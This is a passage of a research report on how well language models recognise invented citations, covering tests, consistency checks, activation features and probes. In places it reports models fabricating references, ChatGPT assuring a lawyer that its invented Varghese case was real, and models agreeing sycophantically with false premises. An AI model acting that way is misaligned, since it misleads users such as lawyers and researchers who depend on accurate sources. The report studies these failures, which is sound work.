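Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted a reference that had the title of a real paper on molecular data, ATOM3D, but listed ten authors, seven of whom were not among the paper's 13. The model stated that the author list matched. It also accepted "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", a reference whose preprint number belongs to a different paper. When it flagged a reference to a real work and proposed a correction, the correction was right only 36% of the time.

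Some results for other recent models look much better. Li and colleagues gave chatbots references in which a single field, such as the title or year, might be wrong. GPT-5.5 flagged 96.7% of the altered references as hallucinated, along with 5.9% of the real ones. Claude 4.7 Opus flagged 86.9% of the altered references and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.3%, and each flagged fewer than 3% of the real ones. GPT-5.5 identified 98.5% of the altered publication years, which would be remarkable from memory alone. Chatbots can often search the web, so these figures should not count as closed-book results. The altered references also describe real papers rather than invented ones.

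Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that GPT-5 with search tools caught 82.8% of the errors in their collection of legal briefs, nearly 20 percentage points more than without search. It therefore caught about 63% without search. This figure covers nonexistent citations, many of them with implausible volumes or reporters, and four other types of error.

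None of these tests used a late-2026 model with equal numbers of real and wholly invented sources that look alike. The newest models have memorized more than GPT-4 had, and they may be very good at recognizing famous sources. But high scores for finding wrong authors or comparing case names are not evidence that a model can recognize an invented source from memory.

### Telling a model not to guess

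People often try to make a model more reliable by telling it to admit when it is unsure. When Chen and colleagues gave this instruction on their two citation-listing tasks, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B abstained on about a third of the questions, but Mistral 7B, the third open model, hardly ever did. Qwen3 14B had already abstained on about 10% without the instruction. Even Llama 3.1 8B, the most responsive model, gave a specific authority in most of its failed answers.

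All three models almost never answered correctly with either prompt, so the experiment can't show whether they abstained on the questions they would otherwise have got wrong. A model that abstained at random would also make fewer false statements, but its remaining answers would be no more trustworthy.

Older data from Dahl and colleagues contain some evidence that a model can abstain more often where it knows less. They gave GPT-4 a case's name and asked for its citation. Although the prompt demanded only a citation, GPT-4 abstained on 10% of Supreme Court cases, 25% of appeals court cases and 39% of district court cases, while its share of correct answers fell from 28% to 2% and then to less than 1%. It still gave a wrong citation for 61% of the district court cases.

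The same models never abstained when the researchers asked whether a case was real, because the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no". Adding "cannot tell" as a third answer would let a model avoid guessing, though the three open models' results suggest that some models would seldom use it.

### Why a model may confirm its own invention

ChatGPT invented the *Varghese* case and then told Mata's lawyer that it was real. This can happen partly because a chatbot has no separate record of which of its earlier statements were true. With each new question, the software normally sends the model the conversation so far, including the invented citation and any summary of the supposed decision. The model then computes a likely continuation of that text. Writers who name a case and describe its holding rarely go on to deny that the case exists, so a confirmation is a likely continuation.

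The wording of the question can make this worse. A user who asks what the court held in *Varghese* assumes that there was a decision. Dahl and colleagues tested how models respond to false assumptions by asking them what a judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote. GPT-4 answered as if the dissent existed for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. The rates were 34% and 41% for GPT-3.5, and at least 98% for PaLM 2.

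They also asked the models when the Supreme Court had overruled decisions it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false assumption 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and PaLM 2 100%. The researchers see this as a kind of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it would reject the same belief unprompted.

Llama 2 accepted these false assumptions no more than 3% of the time, but many of its answers about dissents wrongly stated that the case or the judge did not exist. A model may therefore contradict the user without having more accurate information.

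This evidence about self-confirmation is indirect, because the false assumptions came from the researchers and not from the model's earlier answers. The models are also old, and developers have since had time to train against sycophancy. Still, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of the invented cases when asked directly whether they were real, but accepted most of the invented dissents when the question assumed they existed. It is safer to ask whether a source exists before asking about its contents.

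Starting a new conversation should help, because it removes the earlier answer from the prompt. The user should paste in only the citation and ask a neutral question, without mentioning where the citation came from or what it is supposed to prove.

A new conversation does not change the model's weights, however, and those weights made the invented citation probable. Even in a new conversation, a model could therefore catch its own fabrications less often than it catches names that researchers made up, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*.

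## Asking for details, repeating the question and comparing models

One way to check whether a paper exists is to ask a model several times who wrote it, rather than whether it is real. If the paper is real and the model has learned enough about it, the answer should stay the same. If the paper is invented, the model has learned no authors for it and may name different ones each time. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* to build a test that needs no search engine or database. They borrowed the idea from police interviewing. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions, such as what the suspect was holding, because agreement on a detail is stronger evidence than agreement on "yes".

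### How the test works

The researchers asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for every title and labeled it invented if the search returned nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and the older GPT-3 and three sizes of Llama 2 between 66% and 77%. The researchers then asked each model, in separate sessions, to judge whether its own titles existed.

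For the direct queries, the researchers asked the model whether the reference existed, using three wordings. One was the plain question, and the other two mentioned that a language model or an assistant had produced the reference. The model answered each version ten times, and its score was the share of answers containing "yes".

The indirect query was a request for the source's authors, made in three separate sessions. The same model then compared the three answers in pairs and estimated how much the names in each pair overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The score is the average of the three estimates, written as a number from 0 to 1. A reply without a list of authors counts as no overlap.

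| | *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (real) | "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" (apparently invented) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Jonathan Katz, Yehuda Lindell | Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov, Omri Weinstein |
| Second answer | Jonathan Katz, Yehuda Lindell | Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra, Amit Sahai |
| Third answer | Jonathan Katz, Yehuda Lindell | Anup Rao, Amir Yehudayoff |
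| Overlap of the three pairs | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The answers about the survey come from the paper's illustrations. The answers about the textbook were written for this report, though GPT-4 did score 1 on it. If two lists had matched and the third had not, the score would have been about 0.33. The score doesn't depend on whether the listed authors are correct, so a model that gave the same wrong names three times would also score 1.

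### How well it worked

Agrawal and colleagues report their results as AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random invented title as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. GPT-4 reached 0.878 with the indirect query and 0.887 with the plain direct question. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, the indirect query scored higher than all three direct ones. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best AUC for every model, but no method worked well on the smallest Llama 2.

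The paper also lists indirect scores for 120 randomly chosen titles, 30 real and 30 invented from each of two models. The rates below are calculated from that list.

| Rule | GPT-4: detection rate | GPT-4: false alarm rate | ChatGPT: detection rate | ChatGPT: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only titles that score 0 | 87% | 7% | 77% | 27% |
| Flag titles that score below 0.5 | 90% | 30% | 97% | 43% |

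Each figure is based on 30 titles, so it could easily be off by ten points. Some labels are also doubtful. For example, ChatGPT's "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" was labeled real in the Bing search because it resembled a news headline.

In 2023, GPT-4 identified many of its own made-up sources as fake, more than ChatGPT's repeated assurances that *Varghese* was real would suggest. In a new session, even asking directly whether a source existed worked about as well as asking who wrote it.

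However, the test was easier than checking someone else's bibliography. The model had produced the real titles itself, and many were standard textbooks, so the false alarm rate would probably be higher on a specialist's reference list. Agrawal and colleagues say that a publication index would be more accurate if detection were the only aim.

### When repeated answers mislead

GPT-4 generated the title of a nonexistent book, *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When it was asked three times who wrote the book, all three answers named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another made-up title, which began with "Exploratory Data Analysis", two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book of that name. In these cases, the agreement between answers is evidence only that the model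 learned about a similar book in training. This problem is probably common, because Zhao and colleagues found that models often generate fake titles that closely paraphrase real ones.

Models can attribute invented papers to a well-known researcher in the same way. In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, found a submission that cited "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 article under his name that he had never written, as he explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). He later came across several more citations of it, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026). A later paper, summarized in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, describes the reference as a combination of real authors, journals, dates and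 keywords. A model asked who wrote the article might well name Williamson every time. Once published papers cite the article, their reference lists can add repeated mentions of it to the training text of later models.

Obscure real sources cause the opposite error. ChatGPT scored 0 on 8 of the 30 real titles, including *Handbook of Imaging Materials*. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Niimi in which the accuracy of models' references rose with the logarithm of the cited paper's citation count. A model may therefore recognize a little-cited title without being able to name its authors.

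Court cases would probably be harder still. In Dahl and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 almost never gave the right reporter citation for a lower-court case. Three attempts would therefore seldom agree, and nearly every ordinary case would look invented. A checker could ask for something easier, such as the court or the decade, but then three guesses would often agree by chance.

Larger models don't necessarily make fewer stable errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as stable if a model's usual answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. On general knowledge and science questions, the larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable ones. A detector based on disagreement between samples had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the stable ones,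 which is no better than guessing.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar weakness in newer models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check with ten answers per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level of agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of them.

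Part of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content for only 35% of questions. A yes-or-no question about a citation has the same problem, since a model biased toward "real" will repeat "real" no matter how often someone asks. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes SAC3, a method that also rephrases the question and compares different models, which should expose some of these biases.

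### References that come up again

Repeating the request can also help someone using a model to find references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. On average, 51% of GPT-5's real citations repeated a title it had already given for the same request, compared with 4% of its fabricated ones. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 58% and 23%.

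GPT-5 fabricated about half of its citations overall and DeepSeek about 14%. Together with the repetition figures, these rates suggest that over 90% of each model's repeated titles were real. But the titles that came up most often were famous papers that few people need help confirming, such as those that introduced U-Net, a network for analyzing medical images, and NeRF, a method for building 3D scenes from photographs.

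*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found much the same in an audit of ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models gave 69,557 citations on topics in engineering, climate science, medicine and AI, and Naser looked for each one in three academic databases. The searches confirmed 28.6% of the citations that a model gave in only one of three attempts at the same prompt, and 88.9% of those it gave in at least two.

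### Agreement between ten models

Naser also counted how many models had named each title.

| Models that named the title | Share confirmed as real |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

The 16.5% is not the overall accuracy. Of all 69,557 citations, 40,529, or 58%, were confirmed.

A rule that keeps only titles named by three or more models discards many real ones. Out of every 100 titles that only one model named, it discards about 17 confirmed titles along with 83 unconfirmed ones, but out of every 100 that two models named, it discards 87 confirmed titles along with 13 unconfirmed ones. Naser does not report how many titles were in each group, so the total loss is unknown. For most purposes, it would make more sense to also keep the titles that two models named and look them up.

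The actual losses are probably larger, because Naser counted a citation as real only if it scored at least 80 out of 100 for similarity in title, authors and year. More than half of the citations that failed scored between 65 and 79. Naser had a model with web search check 75 of these, and 71 were genuine, so many of the supposed fabrications were real works with some details wrong.

The benefit of agreement may also be smaller than it looks, because some of Naser's prompts gave the model a list of papers to choose from. The models fabricated 55% of citations when asked for seminal work and 74% when asked for recent work, but only 42% across the whole collection, most likely because it includes titles copied from those lists. If the agreement figures also include these titles, models sometimes agreed because they had been given the same lists.

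This rule filters references that models suggest, but it is much less useful for checking a reference that a person supplies. The median citation count of each model's confirmed works ranged from 359 to about 1,130, whereas Naser puts the typical median in these fields at 50 to 100. So ten models could all omit a genuine but minor paper simply because they suggest better-known ones.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

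Someone might check a supplied reference by asking several models the same question and taking a vote. A vote helps most when the models' errors are independent, and there is good evidence that they often aren't. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

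Models' errors are also correlated on forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Overlapping training text is a likely cause. Developers draw on many of the same websites and books, so their models learn the same popular associations, such as the one between Tukey and exploratory data analysis. Models from one company may share even more. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore be less useful for checking each other than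 their individual scores suggest.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors. Their questions were open-ended, which probably explains much of the difference, because an open-ended question has a huge number of possible wrong answers. A multiple-choice question usually has only three. "Is this case real?" has one, so any two models that get it wrong will agree.

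It is therefore better to ask several models who wrote a paper, or what page a case starts on, and compare their answers with the citation. The prompt should leave those details out, since a model could otherwise copy them. A matching page number would be strong evidence that the source exists, because a model is unlikely to guess the right page. A match on a famous author would be much weaker evidence.

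### Judging a citation by its appearance

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a citation, with no information about which works exist. Its 27 features include the length of the title, the number of authors, the year, the wording of the journal's name and whether there is a DOI. The best version had an AUC of 0.876. When Naser trained it on citations from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the AUC averaged 0.834. GPT-4o-mini's fabrications were the easiest to detect, at 0.916, and Kimi K2.5's were the hardest, at 0.672.

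The classifier relied most on the number of authors, the length of the author list and how recent the year was. Unconfirmed citations listed slightly fewer authors (1.81 on average, compared with 2.07) and had somewhat later years. Only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the confirmed ones. No feature was much use alone, and the best, the year, had an AUC of 0.619.

Some of this success may come from how Naser labeled the data. Authors and year made up 40% of the matching score, so a citation to a real work could be labeled fabricated because its author list was incomplete. Confirmed citations copied from the supplied lists may also have had a recognizable format. That format would be a weaker signal in a finished manuscript, where an author or a reference manager has put every entry into the same style.

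A language model might get a similar score in a closed-book test by using the same clues, which is another reason to match the real and invented references in form.

Naser suggests using the classifier as a first filter and estimates that it could avoid 40% to 60% of database lookups. But that reduction depends on rejecting flagged citations without looking them up, and some of them will be real. Someone with a long reference list would do better to use the scores to decide which entries to look up first.

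## Whether models internally recognise names they know

All the methods so far depend on a model's answers. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Several studies have found activations that differ between names a model knows facts about and names it doesn't. These activations are indirect evidence of whether a source exists.

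### How researchers read activations

A model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because models represent concepts as overlapping combinations of many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break these lists into simpler parts. It learns a large dictionary of fixed patterns, called features, and approximately rebuilds each list by adding a few of them together:

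x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list for one token, each d is a feature, each a is the amount of that feature, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, so nearly all the amounts are zero for any one token. A feature is active when its amount is above zero. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages in which it is active. They can also steer the model, which means adding more of the feature to x while the model runs, to see how the output changes.

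### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied sparse autoencoders to two sizes of Gemma 2. They took thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete facts about each one, such as who directed a film. They labeled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Some labels are probably wrong, since a model can guess facts correctly or have learned only facts that the test left out.

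For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They then chose the features that best separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One of the chosen features responds mainly to known names, such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*. Another responds mainly to unknown ones, including "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and an invented player called Wilson Brown. Llama 3.1 8B has similar features.

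Gemma 2 2B's known-name and unknown-name features are useful but imperfect indicators of whether the model knows a name. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested both features on 800 names that Ferrando and colleagues had set aside. The known-name feature had an AUC of 0.874, and the unknown-name feature had an AUC of 0.745.

Ferrando and colleagues also added a large amount of the unknown-name feature to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model then declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they added the known-name feature instead, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player it had previously declined to discuss. On average, however, the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce them in Llama.

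Che and Li found that these features, at their normal strength, have little effect on whether the model answers, despite what the steering experiments seem to show. They reproduced the main effect of those experiments, in which steering raised abstentions on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. But that steering pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set it to a high value within its normal range, abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

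They also tested names with a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. The model's answers were 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying the known-name feature's value from the common-name question into the alias question recovered none of this gain, but copying all the activations at the same point recovered nearly all of it. The activations for a name therefore contain information that the model uses, but the published feature carries very little of it.

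### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of what determines whether a model answers. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and traced how these features strengthened or weakened one another in producing an answer. They then checked the results by changing the same features in the original model.

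In one example, they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. It apologized and said that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. The same model completed the plain sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", so the apology comes from its training as an assistant. Their tracing suggests that the model reaches the apology as follows:

1. The word "sport" activates features that favor naming a sport.
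2. Features that respond to any conversation between a person and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
3. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
4. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, and their influence outweighs that of the sport features.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

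The researchers tested this account by changing the strength of these features while the model answered each question. When they strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes answered with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, which does not fit the account.

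The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary values, the same weakness Che and Li found in the Gemma experiments. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are among the successes.

### A paper by a familiar researcher

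In another example, they asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a mismatched citation, because the paper is real and very famous but Karpathy is not one of its authors. They then asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper by him without verifying the information.

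When the model was asked about Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model made up an answer. When it was asked about Karpathy, several of the features that had been active for Michael Jordan were active again, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed those shared features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

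Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written. Once the model had started to answer, a famous deep learning paper was a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher. Both researchers have published papers, so the two cases differed in how familiar the names were.

This is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues present their explanation tentatively. A larger experiment supports the general idea. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They looked for errors that come from a strong association with the subject, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago because the two often appear together in text. To find these association errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's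 name and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

Association errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, but only 1% of those about the least popular. Classifiers trained on the models' activations separated these errors from correct answers with an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 to 0.93 for other errors. When the researchers trained Llama to decline questions it would get wrong, it declined 82% of new questions that led to other errors, but only 33% of those that led to association errors. A model's activations can therefore be very similar whether it recalls a fact about a famous subject correctly or gets it wrong.

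### Familiar names and existing sources

Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a model recognizes a court case or the title of a publication. The closest examples are the film and song titles in the Gemma experiments. In the Haiku experiments, the questions about papers included a researcher's name, and the model had to supply the title.

The Gemma features are also limited as existence checkers for a more basic reason, which is that practically all the names used to find them are real. Ferrando and colleagues took both the known and the unknown names from Wikidata, and they selected the unknown-name feature because it responds to real things that the model knows little about. It was active on 53% of 283 songs released after the training cutoff in Gemma 2 2B, and on 76% of them in Llama. A checker that treated this feature as a sign of fabrication would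 have wrongly rejected every song that activated it.

Gemma 2 2B doesn't recognise the name of Leo Barnhorst, a real basketball player. When asked where he was born, it answered Berlin. When researchers strengthened its unknown-name feature, it replied that it couldn't find any information about him. The second answer is better, but it is no evidence that Barnhorst didn't exist. Likewise, a model's failure to recognise an ordinary district court ruling is no evidence that the ruling doesn't exist.

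The opposite mistake can happen when an invented citation contains familiar names. A made-up case can involve well-known companies, as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* involves a large airline, and a fake article can be credited to a real expert. If the model's response depends on recognizing the people or companies, it could accept the citation without having any information about the case or article, much as Haiku did with Karpathy.

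Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared famous, obscure and invented names using four sizes of a Polish model called Bielik. The main test had 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka asked each model a question of the form "Who is this person?" and measured how concentrated its activations were on a few neurons before it began to answer. The first three columns of results are AUCs. The last column counts the famous athletes for whom all five of the model's answers were right, under lenient marking.

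| Model size (parameters) | Famous vs. invented | Famous vs. obscure | Obscure vs. invented | Famous athletes described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 33 of 42 |

The activations separated famous names from obscure real ones at least as well as from invented ones. They were much worse at separating obscure real names from invented ones, which is what a citation checker most needs to do. These AUCs are also somewhat inflated, because Brzezinka reported the best layer for each comparison. In the main comparison, choosing the best layer could produce an AUC of about 0.70 even from randomly shuffled labels, so the smallest model's 0.70 may reflect no real difference. A classifier trained on the activations did better,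 at 0.82 to 0.91, but the spelling of the invented names could account for part of that.

The last column is further evidence that recognizing a name is different from knowing about the person. The smallest model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the model reliably described only 6 of the 42 famous athletes.

Some other results look better than they are because the invented names are easy to spot. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report an AUC of 1.0 for separating questions about real and invented things in Gemma 2 2B. The invented things included a country called Norlandia. A simple measure of how the model encodes the name, taken before any layer had processed it, was already 83% accurate. The model's activations also separated common real names from obscure real ones, with an AUC of 0.993, so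 they conclude that the signal tracks how well the model knows a name and not just whether the thing exists. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), classifiers for familiarity had AUCs of 0.859 to 0.934, but a program that used only spelling reached 0.786.

### Whether a model can report what it recognizes

Someone using a chatbot sees only its answers, so an internal signal of familiarity helps them only if the answers reflect it. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. Gemma favored "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the known-name and unknown-name features moved its answers in the expected directions, but the change was slight for unknown names.

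The Bielik models made even less use of the signal. Brzezinka collected 2,520 of their answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. Llama 3.1 8B declined many of Ferrando and colleagues' questions about unknown names without any steering. All of these models can tell famous names from unfamiliar ones internally, so the difference probably comes from how developers trained them to respond.

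*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested more broadly whether models can report on their own activations. The researchers recorded the activations associated with a word, such as "bread", and added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one.

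When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognized the injection. This matters for citation checking because users who ask a chatbot about a court case do not inject anything into it, and they rarely explain what kind of internal signal they want it to report.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that these experiments show introspection. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could often detect real injections, but they also frequently reported injections in the new trials. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two situations apart. The models may have noticed only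 that something was odd. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it.

They also reexamined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did about as well as the models, so a correct prediction did not require access to the activations. Likewise, a model that calls an invented case unfamiliar may be judging only the style of its name, as Llama 2 may have done.

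Other researchers have reproduced the basic injection result, including in an open model, Qwen-32B (*Latent Introspection*, 2026). *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that the effect in open models depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, but that some evidence of introspection remains after several controls. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small amount of extra training raised the detection rate for injections to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms.

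A model could check citations without introspecting in any deep sense, as long as its answers reliably followed its internal signal of whether it recognizes a name. Haiku's default refusal makes its answers depend partly on this recognition, and the Anthropic researchers point out that the mechanism may not involve introspection. Extra training might strengthen the connection in other models. But if the signal barely separates obscure names from invented ones, as in the smaller Bielik models, even a model whose answers followed it perfectly would mistake many real but obscure names for fakes.

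## Detecting fabricated citations from a model's activations

Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect fabricated citations from a model's activations. Probes distinguish correct references from incorrect ones fairly well when a language model has written them, with AUCs of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. It is less clear whether probes detect much that a classifier using only the wording would miss.

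### How to train a probe

Researchers who want to detect invented titles could work as follows:

1. Ask a model for references on many topics, look up every title, and label it right or wrong.
2. Run each finished reference through the model as ordinary text, and save one layer's activations for each token of the title.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the saved activations and labels.
4. Test it on references about topics that were not in the training set.

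The logistic regression computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Fitting chooses w and b so that p is high for tokens in wrong titles and low for tokens in right ones. The language model itself does not change.

Step 4 uses separate topics for training and testing because models cite the same famous papers again and again. If references on cryptography were in both sets, a probe could score well just by memorizing a few cryptography papers.

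### Probes for authors, titles and other fields

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on academic references. (They are not the group that made LegalCiteBench.) They collected about 108,000 references by asking nine open models for sources on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles. They checked each field against OpenAlex and had a model with web search review the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample of 200.

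The models often produced incorrect references. When asked for 15 references at once, Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model, got the title right 40% of the time and the authors 13% of the time. Only 8% of its references had every field right. The citation style made no measurable difference. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning got 0.4% of references entirely right, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary version, so the extra training seems to have made recall worse.

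The researchers then trained a separate probe for each citation field on Qwen2.5-32B's activations. On new topics, the probes had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 for the field they were trained on. When they were tested on a different field, such as when an author probe was applied to titles, their AUCs were between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in different fields separately. However, probes carried over noticeably better between fields in Mistral Small 24B, so the separation is partly specific to Qwen2.5-32B. Names and title words also produce different activations for many reasons unrelated to errors, so a probe could fail on a new field even if the two kinds of error had something in common.

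These labels record whether a field is correct, not whether the cited work exists. A reference that gives a real paper's title with the wrong authors counts as an error for the author probe, even though the paper exists. The title probe comes closest to testing whether the work exists, and its best AUC was 0.89.

The results for individual layers suggest that much of the signal comes from the text. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done very little processing. The author probe scored 0.935 at its best layer, layer 46, and still scored 0.892 at its worst, layer 8. Chen and colleagues do not compare their probes with a classifier that reads only the words.

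### Switching off neurons

In the same study, the researchers tried to find individual neurons involved in the errors. Each of the model's 64 layers has 27,648 neurons, which are intermediate values the layer computes, for a total of about 1.77 million. The researchers measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to its layer's whole output and averaged this over the tokens in a field.

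They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, leaving only the neurons that best predict errors. Because the selection can depend on the sample, they repeated this on 20 random half-samples of the data and kept the neurons selected in more than 60% of them. Of these, they kept only the neurons that were more active when the field was wrong, which left between 30 and 224 per field. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, it selected no neurons.

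To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers set them to zero or multiplied them by four while the model wrote new references. As a control, they set the same number of random neurons to zero. The table shows how often each field was right when they changed the neurons chosen for that field.

| Field | Neurons chosen | Unchanged model | Chosen neurons off | Random neurons off | Chosen neurons × 4 |
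|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the chosen neurons improved titles and authors by just over six percentage points each but made years and venues worse, so the average gain over the unchanged model was only about one point. Chen and colleagues emphasize the comparison with random neurons, where the average difference is 8.6 points, but much of that difference arises because switching off random neurons made the results worse. Each condition had only about 100 references, so a change of six points could be due to chance.

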